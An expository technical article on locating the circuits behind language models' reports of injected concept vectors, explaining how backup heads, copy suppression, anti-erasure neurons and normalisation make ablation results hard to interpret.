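# Self-repair and backup circuits when locating how language models come to report changes in their own activations

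## What is being located when a model reports a change in its own activations?

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a language model can report on its own internal state. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that encode what the model has computed so far. The experimenter adds another list of numbers, a vector that represents a concept such as "bread", to these activations without changing the input text, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Some models sometimes say yes, and sometimes also name the concept. To find out which parts of the network turn the added vector into a report, researchers disable components, or replace their outputs with outputs from another run, and check whether the model still reports the change. The results are hard to interpret, chiefly because later parts of a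 network often compensate when an earlier part is removed.

### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To get the vector for a word, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded its activations on the last token before the reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words filled in, leaving what is particular to the word.

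The main test used 50 random words. In each trial, Lindsey first told the model that the experimenter could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so half the time, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injected trials, Lindsey added the vector, scaled by a strength factor, at one layer (the injection layer), from the line break before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. A second language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed an injected thought before the concept word appeared. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

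Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey counted no false positives for the production models in 100 control trials without an injection, so lucky guessing does not explain the successes. When the injection was weak, the models usually denied noticing anything. When it was strong, the injected concept could take over the reply. For example, after a strong injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust instead of answering.

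Two further controls narrow down what the model responds to. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often, though other models do show a bias towards yes under injection. Random vectors produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials, even when their size matched a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength of the main test. The size of the disturbance is therefore a poor explanation for the reports, and the anomaly signal must be something more specific. An anomaly signal here means any internal change caused by the injection that the model could use to detect that its state is unusual.

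### The parts of a transformer

Claude is a transformer, and so are the openly available models on which most of the follow-up work runs: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. At every token position a transformer maintains a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the stream after layer $l$ as

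$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m^l$ the output of its MLP. A concept injection adds one more term to this sum, the concept vector times its strength.

The attention part consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight the current position should give to each earlier position, then brings in a mix of information from those positions using these weights. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if the injection is applied only to earlier tokens, its effect must pass through at least one head to reach the position where the model answers.

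The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Its units can respond nonlinearly, for instance by staying inactive until some quantity in the stream passes a threshold.

The model normalises the final stream before converting it into words. It divides the vector by its overall size, $\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. An unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. All components share the same divisor, so a change in one component's output slightly alters the weight of all the others.

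### Why noticing is harder to explain than naming

Lindsey's question covers both detection, in which the model affirms an injection, and identification, in which it names the injected concept. Identification can require very little computation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a "bread" direction in a late layer, after which it is unsurprising that the model outputs "bread". The unembedding matrix is applied to the residual stream only a few layers later, so the injected vector raises the logit of its own word almost directly. This happened in one of Lindsey's failed trials with a late injection layer. The model denied any injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and only then changed its answer.

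Detection has no such shortcut, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the word "yes". For the answer to depend on whether an injection took place, some part of the network has to detect that the current state fits poorly with the rest of the context, and that result has to affect the output. Lindsey speculates that an anomaly detector does this. Because normal activity changes with the prompt, the mechanism must be more elaborate than a check against one fixed baseline, which a single MLP layer could in principle perform with a unit for each direction of departure. It must also have developed for some other purpose, since the models' training included no injections.

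There is good evidence that a model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 words in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In 4,733 replies, Qwen affirmed an injection but named a specific wrong concept, and in 74.8% of these it named "apple", regardless of the word injected. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that it no longer acted on the reply, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it named the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 43 words rather than about 12 for injections at layer 35. These results suggest that the model detects a disturbance early and identifies the concept, if at all, from the vector's continuing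 effect on its own words.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into an earlier turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed it before asking the model about the injection. With suitable prompting, the model could often pick the concept from a list of nine. Across 24 versions of the prompt, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation. Lederman and Mahowald object that this kind of design does not clearly separate recognition of the concept from a leftover effect of the injection that merely makes the concept's name more probable. At least for the larger models, a component that matters for naming the concept should not be assumed to matter for detecting the injection.

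### Removing and swapping components

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. The replacement can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its output on another input (resample ablation). Zero ablation can push later layers into states that never normally occur, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. They also tested published accounts of how models perform particular tasks, none of which involved self-reports, and found that the accounts' scores shifted markedly with small changes in ablation method.

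Concept injection has the advantage that the runs with and without the injection contain identical text. Replacing an activation in the injected run with its value from the uninjected run therefore removes what the injection contributed and leaves the processing of the question in place.

Swaps between two such runs can go in either direction. Noising puts a component's value from the run without the signal into the run with it, which tests whether the component's normal value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a value from the run with the signal into the run without it, which tests whether that value is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. A late component's output reflects the computation before it, so patching in that output also brings in the results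 of earlier layers. Denoising at layer 50 can therefore succeed even if the decisive step happened at layer 40.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, applied both directions to self-reports. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". For each direction a search procedure picked out a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers. Giving such a set its uninjected values during an injected run made "none" more frequent; giving a set its injected values during an uninjected run made the model report a position when there was nothing to report. Both effects appeared in all three models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, because they influence whether the model reports a change at all. (Their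 "clean" run is the one without the injection, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use "clean" for the run that shows the behaviour. The two usages are easy to confuse.)

A second distinction concerns what an ablation measures. Write $Y$ for the output of interest, say the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and suppose the experimenter changes a component's value from $z$ to $z'$. The total effect is the resulting change in $Y$ when every later component is free to respond:

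$$TE = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z)).$$

The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the experimenter makes the same replacement but holds all other components at their original values. It captures only what the component itself writes to the output. Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect is easy to compute once the normalisation factor $\sigma$ is also frozen. The experimenter subtracts the component's old output from its new one, divides by $\sigma$, and applies the learned rescaling and the unembedding matrix.

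An ordinary ablation, in which the rest of the network runs without further intervention, measures a component's total effect. McGrath and colleagues found that this was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they tested factual recall, not self-reports. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a component can also deprive later components of input they depend on. They warn against treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant.

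### Three meanings of "where"

With these tools in hand, "at which layer does the report arise?" can stand for three different questions.

One question is at which injection layer the model reports most often. For Opus 4.1, it was about two-thirds of the way up. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, Macar and colleagues found that detection peaked with injection in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it detected a thought and let the model name the concept. Success at this forced identification kept rising towards the late layers. In Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald measured the highest detection rate, 53.9% of coherent replies, with injection at layer 30, and the highest rate of correct naming, 13.9%, at layer 70. An injected vector can act only on later layers, so a good injection layer is one that comes before the relevant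 machinery. These results therefore don't show where the model forms its report. Lindsey also took each vector from the layer at which he injected it, so his peak for Opus 4.1 reflects how well that layer represents concepts as well as what later layers do with them.

Another approach is to find components whose removal stops the report or makes it rarer. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from uninjected runs. With injection at layer 37, replacing the layer 45 MLP's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. It also caused the largest drop when they injected eight layers earlier, at layer 29.

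Researchers can also locate where the signal is readable to an observer. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model, the lens showed no difference in the probability of "yes" until about layer 48. The gap peaked around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Other studies use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained separately on the activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares such a probe with the model's own answers on the same trials, at the position where the model will answer. A probe can read a signal that the model does not report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a probe at the last token before the report distinguished injected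 pain from injected sadness with at least 98.2% accuracy, although the models did not report the pain.

The three answers can differ because a signal may enter the stream at one layer and start to affect the answer only much later. A probe can detect the signal anywhere along the way, even where no component uses it. The logit lens detects it only once it resembles a word in the vocabulary. If "yes" first appears at layer 48, that is where the disturbance begins to look like "yes", and other traces of it may have been present well before. Zou and colleagues found a similar spread within a single task. Trials that would end in a position report separated from those that would end in "none" some layers before the stream revealed which position the experimenters had injected.

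Removal seems the most decisive of these tests because it intervenes on the mechanism itself, but the result is hard to interpret when removal has little effect. Macar and colleagues also ablated whole attention layers of Gemma 3 27B, one at a time, and detection barely changed. They consider this consistent with either redundant circuits or a mechanism that runs mainly through the MLPs, and the test alone cannot distinguish between the two.

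Suppose that in an injected trial the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 3. If a layer contributes nothing to this margin, ablating it leaves the margin at 3. If the layer contributes 2, ablating it should cut the margin to 1, but later components may compensate by adding 2, which restores the margin to 3. Even if they added only 1, "yes" would still win. The experimenter gets the same answer in each case, and cannot tell from it whether the layer was idle or other components compensated for its loss.

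## How do later components make up for one that has been removed?

Later components can offset the removal of an earlier one in two ways. Some raise the logit of the answer more than before. Others, which normally lower it, lower it less once the component that promoted the answer is gone. The evidence for both comes from ordinary next-word prediction. None of the studies in this section injected a concept or asked a model about its own state, so applying their findings to self-reports is an extrapolation. Most of the basic findings date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards, though work from 2026 has re-measured some of them.

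### The indirect-object task and its backup heads

The first well-documented case came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's answer margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

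Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Finally, three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it to the output. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name but lower its logit.

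To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found simultaneously. They used mean ablation over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes only the information about which name is correct. The margin fell by only 5%. When they remeasured the direct effects of the remaining heads, several that had contributed little were now writing the correct name. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and called them backup name movers.

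The eight backup heads do not all behave alike. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mainly follow the repeated name. Wang and colleagues describe their cut-off for membership, a 2% effect on the margin, as arbitrary. The ablation also weakened the effect of the two heads that lower the right name's score, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise the margin slightly.

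Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured this circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper mainly about a method for finding hidden backups. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, on which the margin was 2.57 before any ablation. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the margin before and after they removed the three name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
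|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three heads supplied nearly all of the margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The eight named backups made up for 1.11 of the loss and the other heads together made up for 1.17, so a search that stopped at the named backups would miss about half of the attention heads' compensation. The heads' contributions do not add up to the margin because other parts of the model, such as the MLPs, contribute too.

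Removing both groups together shows how much the backups matter. When Gong and colleagues removed the eleven heads one at a time, the drops in the margin added up to 0.67. When they removed all eleven at once, the margin fell by 1.30, 1.9 times as much. Removing a random set of the same size caused no such excess. About half of the original margin remained after all eleven heads were removed, so other parts of the network can also produce the answer.

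They also tested directly whether the growth in the backups' contribution sustains the margin. With the name movers removed, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because components that could still respond made up for part of the second loss.

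The response is gradual. As Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, the size of the backups' outputs grew by 3%, 8% and 15%. Scaling the name movers down in steps of a quarter produced a similarly smooth rise. This growth may not be a reaction to damage, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model.

### The Hydra effect

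Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation they saw came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without any dropout.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual-recall prompts, each of which gave a subject and a relation for the model to complete. For example, the correct completion of a prompt about the sport Honus Wagner plays professionally was "baseball". They applied resample ablation to one whole layer at a time, at the last position, using outputs from 15 other prompts because a single replacement gave noisy results. They then measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

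"The Hydra Effect" describes an example in which ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other later attention layers barely changed. This compensation is named after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

To put a number on the compensation, they computed every layer's direct effect twice, in the intact run and in the run with layer $k$ ablated. Write $\Delta DE$ for the change between the two. For an ablated attention layer, the compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in everything that comes after it:

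$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta DE(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta DE(m^l).$$

The sum over MLPs starts at $k$ because the MLP of the same layer comes after its attention part. With the normalisation factor frozen, the final logit is a sum of direct effects. The total effect of the ablation is therefore what the layer itself stops contributing plus what the later layers add:

$$TE_k \approx \Delta DE(a^k) + CE_k.$$

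McGrath and colleagues found that when a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored roughly 70% of the loss in the logit. For example, if the ablated layer contributed 2 and later layers add 1.4, the logit falls by 0.6. Restoration was incomplete on average. For every layer past the thirteenth, a regression of the compensation on the layer's direct effect gave a slope below one.

The pattern was different at the two ends of the network. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because the layer's output matters mainly as input to later layers. Ablating a very late layer left few components that could respond.

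Attention layers that increased their contribution provided only part of the compensation. Several late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and when McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, these MLPs lowered it less. The MLPs' share of the compensation was larger for later ablated layers, and for layer 23 they provided almost all of it.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to distinguish erasure from backup. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is everything downstream. If $f$ is always $-x$, the downstream part erases whatever $x$ writes, so $x$ never affects the output, which is always zero. If $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, the downstream part is a perfect backup, and the output is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves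 the output unchanged in both cases, even though the intact $x$ produces the entire output in the second.

In the previous section's example, a layer contributes 2 to a "yes" margin of 3. If later layers restored 70% of the loss, ablating that layer would lower the margin from 3 to 2.4, and the model would still say yes. The 70% figure comes from the recall of facts, so we don't know whether it is close to right for self-reports.

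### How copy suppression produces repair

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two that lower the right name, turned out to do much the same thing on all kinds of text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe its job in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be "love", because "love" has just appeared.
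2. Head 10.7 matches this prediction against the words already in the text and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves better continuations such as "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head's input predicts the token, that token is the best match for the head's attention. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and it kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

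In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers promote "Mary", which causes heads 10.7 and 11.10 to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so these two heads attend to it less and lower its logit less. The margin between "Mary" and "John" therefore partly recovers, even though no other component has taken over the name movers' role.

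To see how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The share of head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all components after the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. This fits the 2026 measurements in the table above, where about half of the heads' compensation came from outside the eight backups.

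Backup heads copy the names they attend to, and they attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to that name more and so raise its logit.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they respond to the prediction itself by removing the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal that reaches them. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so they must depend on some other part of what the name movers write.

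*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar split in Pythia-410M, an open model. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, one after another, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell towards zero. In a second test, they left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still responded as they would to an ablation, but the backup heads hardly responded. At least in this model, then, removing the original head's output from a backup head's input does not seem to be enough to trigger the backup response.

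Components that lower a logit can have backups too. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7, head 11.10 often made up for it, because the prediction that 10.7 would have reduced was still strong at the next layer. So if removing a suspected suppressor doesn't raise the answer's logit, either the component wasn't suppressing the answer or a backup took over. The same ambiguity arises when removing a component thought to raise a logit doesn't lower it.

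### Single heads on ordinary text

The studies from 2022 and 2023 left open whether repair was limited to narrow tasks, or to drastic ablations such as removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024) addressed both questions in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by ablating one attention head at a time on general text. For the smaller models, including several from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They also tested Llama-7B on a smaller sample.

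They define self-repair as the gap between the change that actually occurs and the change one would expect from the head's direct effect alone:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to that logit. Replacing the head's output with the one it produces on an unrelated text reduces the contribution to about zero, so $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

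The formula can also give a negative result. Removing a head that raises the correct logit by 0.5 might lower that logit by 0.8, because later components depended on the head's output. Rushing and Nanda regard this as downstream breakage, which is distinct from self-repair. Breakage and repair can occur in the same ablation, and the formula gives only their sum.

Most heads have a noticeable effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed repair. So did some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer comes after them to respond, but the final normalisation can offset part of the lost effect.

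The repair was usually partial and varied widely by token. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the loss on one token and most of it on another. Sometimes they added more than the head had originally contributed, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. For one head in Pythia-410M, the size of its direct effect on a token had almost no relation to how much the logit fell when the head was removed.

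Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they often stay at the top of the ranking even when repair greatly reduces their measured effect. Repair can more easily change which components near the threshold are kept. If later layers repair one such component by 80% and another by 20%, an experimenter may discard the first and keep the second although they contribute equally.

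This reassurance applies less well to concept injection because it is based on averages over general text. Rushing and Nanda warn that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on a narrow set of prompts. Lindsey's self-report test uses nearly the same question in every trial, so the amount of repair there could be far above or below the average.

### Anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues traced part of the repair to whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda examined it at the level of individual neurons inside MLPs. They use "erasure" for a later component partly cancelling what an earlier one wrote, and "anti-erasure" for the loss of that cancellation when the earlier component is ablated.

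In their example, a component P adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by adding $-0.7x$. Together they raise the logit by $0.3x$. Ablating P removes its $x$, but it also removes N's $-0.7x$, because N no longer has anything to respond to. The logit therefore falls by only $0.3x$, although P's direct effect was $x$. By the formula above, the self-repair is $0.7x$.

This only works if N depends on P. A third component could instead cause P to raise the logit and N to lower it. Ablating P would then leave N unchanged, and the logit would fall by the full $x$. In the intact model, the two contributions are $x$ and $-0.7x$ in both cases, so they don't show whether N depends on P.

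Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M just before the final MLP layer, selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. In most cases, this neuron had lowered the correct logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring only its overall direct effect would miss the erasure by individual neurons.

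A small number of neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most active neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Freezing the same few anti-erasure neurons on every prompt would therefore not switch off this kind of repair.

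These neurons don't account for everything that happens in the layer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the final layer's neurons barely change after an ablation, while the other 40% shift by small amounts that partly cancel. The contributions of the neurons that repair the most can therefore add up to more than the layer's net repair, because many other neurons slightly reduce it.

### Which components have backups?

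It is odd that a network compensates for damage that does not occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and many layers each reduce whatever error remains in it. Several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it also changes the stream in a way that stops the others. If an experimenter removes that head, this change doesn't happen, so the next capable head does the job instead.

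The indirect-object heads fit this description fairly well. On general text, the "backup" heads sometimes move names without any ablation. In the indirect-object task, they also start moving names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream from before the name movers. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect shrinks when they add its own output to its input, as one would expect if the output indicates that the task is already done.

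Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that later components do not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, or of heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that the work these heads do may be too basic, or too resource-intensive to duplicate, for several layers to share it.

A mechanism that detects an injected vector might be one of several parts that can each detect a disturbance, or it might be a specialised step with no substitute. The methods in this section would not easily show which, because they measure repair of direct effects on a logit. Suppose a component in the middle of the network detects the injection and passes that information to later layers, but does not write anything towards "yes" itself. Its direct effect on the "yes" logit is zero. If an experimenter ablates it and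 a second detector takes over completely, the logit does not change, so the formula gives a self-repair of zero, as it would for a component that does nothing.

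## How does normalisation hide the effect of an ablation?

Some self-repair happens without any later component responding to the ablation. A transformer divides the residual stream by the stream's size before each attention layer and each MLP, and again before the unembedding. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger than before. The answer margin therefore falls by less than the component contributed. The measurements of this effect described below come from next-word prediction and true-or-false judgements, not from self-reports.

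### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and Pythia use a version called LayerNorm. For a stream $z$ with $d$ entries and average entry $\bar z$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = g \odot \frac{z - \bar z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 + \varepsilon}} + b,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which leaves out the average and the offset $b$ and divides by the overall size $\sigma(z)$ from the first section:

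$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = g \odot \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}.$$

In both cases the divisor is proportional to the length (norm) of the vector, which LayerNorm measures after subtracting the average. If the stream becomes 10% shorter, an unchanged output counts for 11% more.

To see when a removal shortens the stream, write the stream as $r + h$, where $h$ is the component's output and $r$ is the rest. The removal changes the squared length by

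$$\|r\|^2 - \|r + h\|^2 = -\|h\|^2 - 2\, r \cdot h.$$

Removing $h$ shortens the residual stream unless $h$ points strongly against the rest of it. Even an output at right angles to the rest adds some length, which is lost when the output is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks more for heads with a high direct effect. Such a head strongly predicts the next token, and other components probably write in the same direction. Replacing $h$ with an output from an unrelated text restores some length, but that output is unlikely to line up with the rest of the stream.

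### A worked example

Suppose a head in the last layer supplies 1 of an answer margin of 5, and removing it cuts the stream's length from 10 to 8.5. Normalisation divides by this length, so the 4 supplied by the other components becomes $4 \times 10/8.5 \approx 4.7$. The measured margin therefore falls by 0.3 rather than by the 1 that the head contributed. The self-repair formula from the previous section gives $-0.3 - (-1) = 0.7$, even though no other component has changed its output.

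Rushing and Nanda derive the general case. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

The division amplifies both the logit the model already had and the loss from ablating the head. The existing logit is usually much larger than one head's direct effect, so the net result is repair. In the example, the existing margin gains 0.88 and the loss from ablating the head grows to 1.18.

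A 15% cut is large for a single head. Rushing and Nanda describe about 5% as unsurprising for a head in the last layer. With a 5% cut, the margin in the example would fall to 4.2. But even a 5% cut can outweigh the loss of a head that contributes little. If the head contributed only 0.1 to the margin, removing it would raise the margin from 5 to $4.9/0.95 \approx 5.2$. The margin rises whenever the head accounts for a larger fraction of the stream's length than of the margin.

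Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M. Zero-ablating a head in the last layer could raise the logit of the correct token, even when the head itself had been raising it. As in Pythia-1B, only the final LayerNorm could respond to the ablation, because the MLP in each layer reads the same residual stream as the attention heads, without their output.

With RMSNorm, the final division multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. It can change the margins between logits, and therefore the probability of each answer when the model samples its reply. The divisions inside later layers can also change which token ranks first, because attention heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

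### Why the estimates disagree

Rushing and Nanda split each head's self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLPs, and a remainder, which they attribute to the final LayerNorm. On the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, the remainder averaged around 30% of that effect across many layers.

The 30% figure is rough. The raw percentages were sometimes extreme, so Rushing and Nanda capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they treat the result more as a sign that the effect exists than as a measurement. They also sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair rather than of the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the repair is 0.5, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, which is more than half of the repair, whereas 30% of the repair is 0.15.

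How often ablation reduces the divisor also depends on the type of ablation. For one Pythia-160M head, chosen because it shows the effect well, zero ablation reduced the divisor on all the selected tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% of them, and resample ablation on 90.66%. Even small reductions can matter. When two tokens' logits are 10 apart, scaling them by 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2, which is a noticeable fraction of a typical large direct effect.

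*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) reports a much lower figure, from a task in which models judged statements true or false. The experimenters took one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict and, instead of deleting them, gave them their values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This changed what some later neurons contributed to the verdict, and the experimenters calculated how much of the change the final normalisation could explain. In three models, with 50 pairs of statements each, it explained at most 0.6% for a plain swap. The share reached 4.5% only when they pushed the neurons four times as far.

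Deleting a signal changes the stream's length differently than reversing it does. Suppose the head in the worked example writes at right angles to the rest of the stream. Deleting its output shortens the stream from 10 to 8.5. Reversing the output leaves the length at 10, so the margin falls from 5 to 3 and no rescaling hides the loss. If the original output was aligned with the rest of the stream, reversing it does shorten the stream, but a push well beyond reversal adds a longer output than the original and eventually lengthens the stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest push made the stream about 12% longer on true statements, so normalisation scaled everything else down. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* explicitly does not extend its low figure to deletion.

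The percentages are also fractions of different quantities. In the worked example, multiplying the remaining margin of 4 by 1.18 adds 0.7, or 70% of the head's direct effect. The same factor changes a neuron's contribution of −0.5 by only −0.09. If that contribution rises to +0.5 because the neuron's input has changed, rescaling explains none of the rise. Normalisation can therefore account for much of a margin's repair but almost none of the change in a particular neuron. The 30% estimate is rough, but it is more relevant to experiments that delete components.

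### Freezing the divisors

An experimenter can remove this kind of compensation by recording every divisor in the run without the ablation and reusing them in the ablated run. In the worked example, the margin then falls from 5 to 4, a drop equal to the head's full contribution.

Gong and colleagues froze the divisor in every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John. They ranked heads by how much more damage removing each one did once the name movers were gone, and checked whether the eight documented backups ranked highest. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Freezing the divisors raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. When they also froze the average that LayerNorm subtracts, it was 0.978.

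With the divisors frozen, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the mean growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had made unrelated heads seem more important after the ablation, which obscured the difference between them and the backups. The AUC doesn't measure what share of the repair comes from normalisation, but the 81% shows that most of the backups' response comes from something other than rescaling.

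Without the head, the model's answer actually loses 0.3, as measured with LayerNorm unfrozen. Freezing LayerNorm gives a loss of 1, which is the amount the head supplied. However, freezing also puts the network in an artificial state, since the network then divides a stream of length 8.5 by the divisor for a stream of length 10. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length most.

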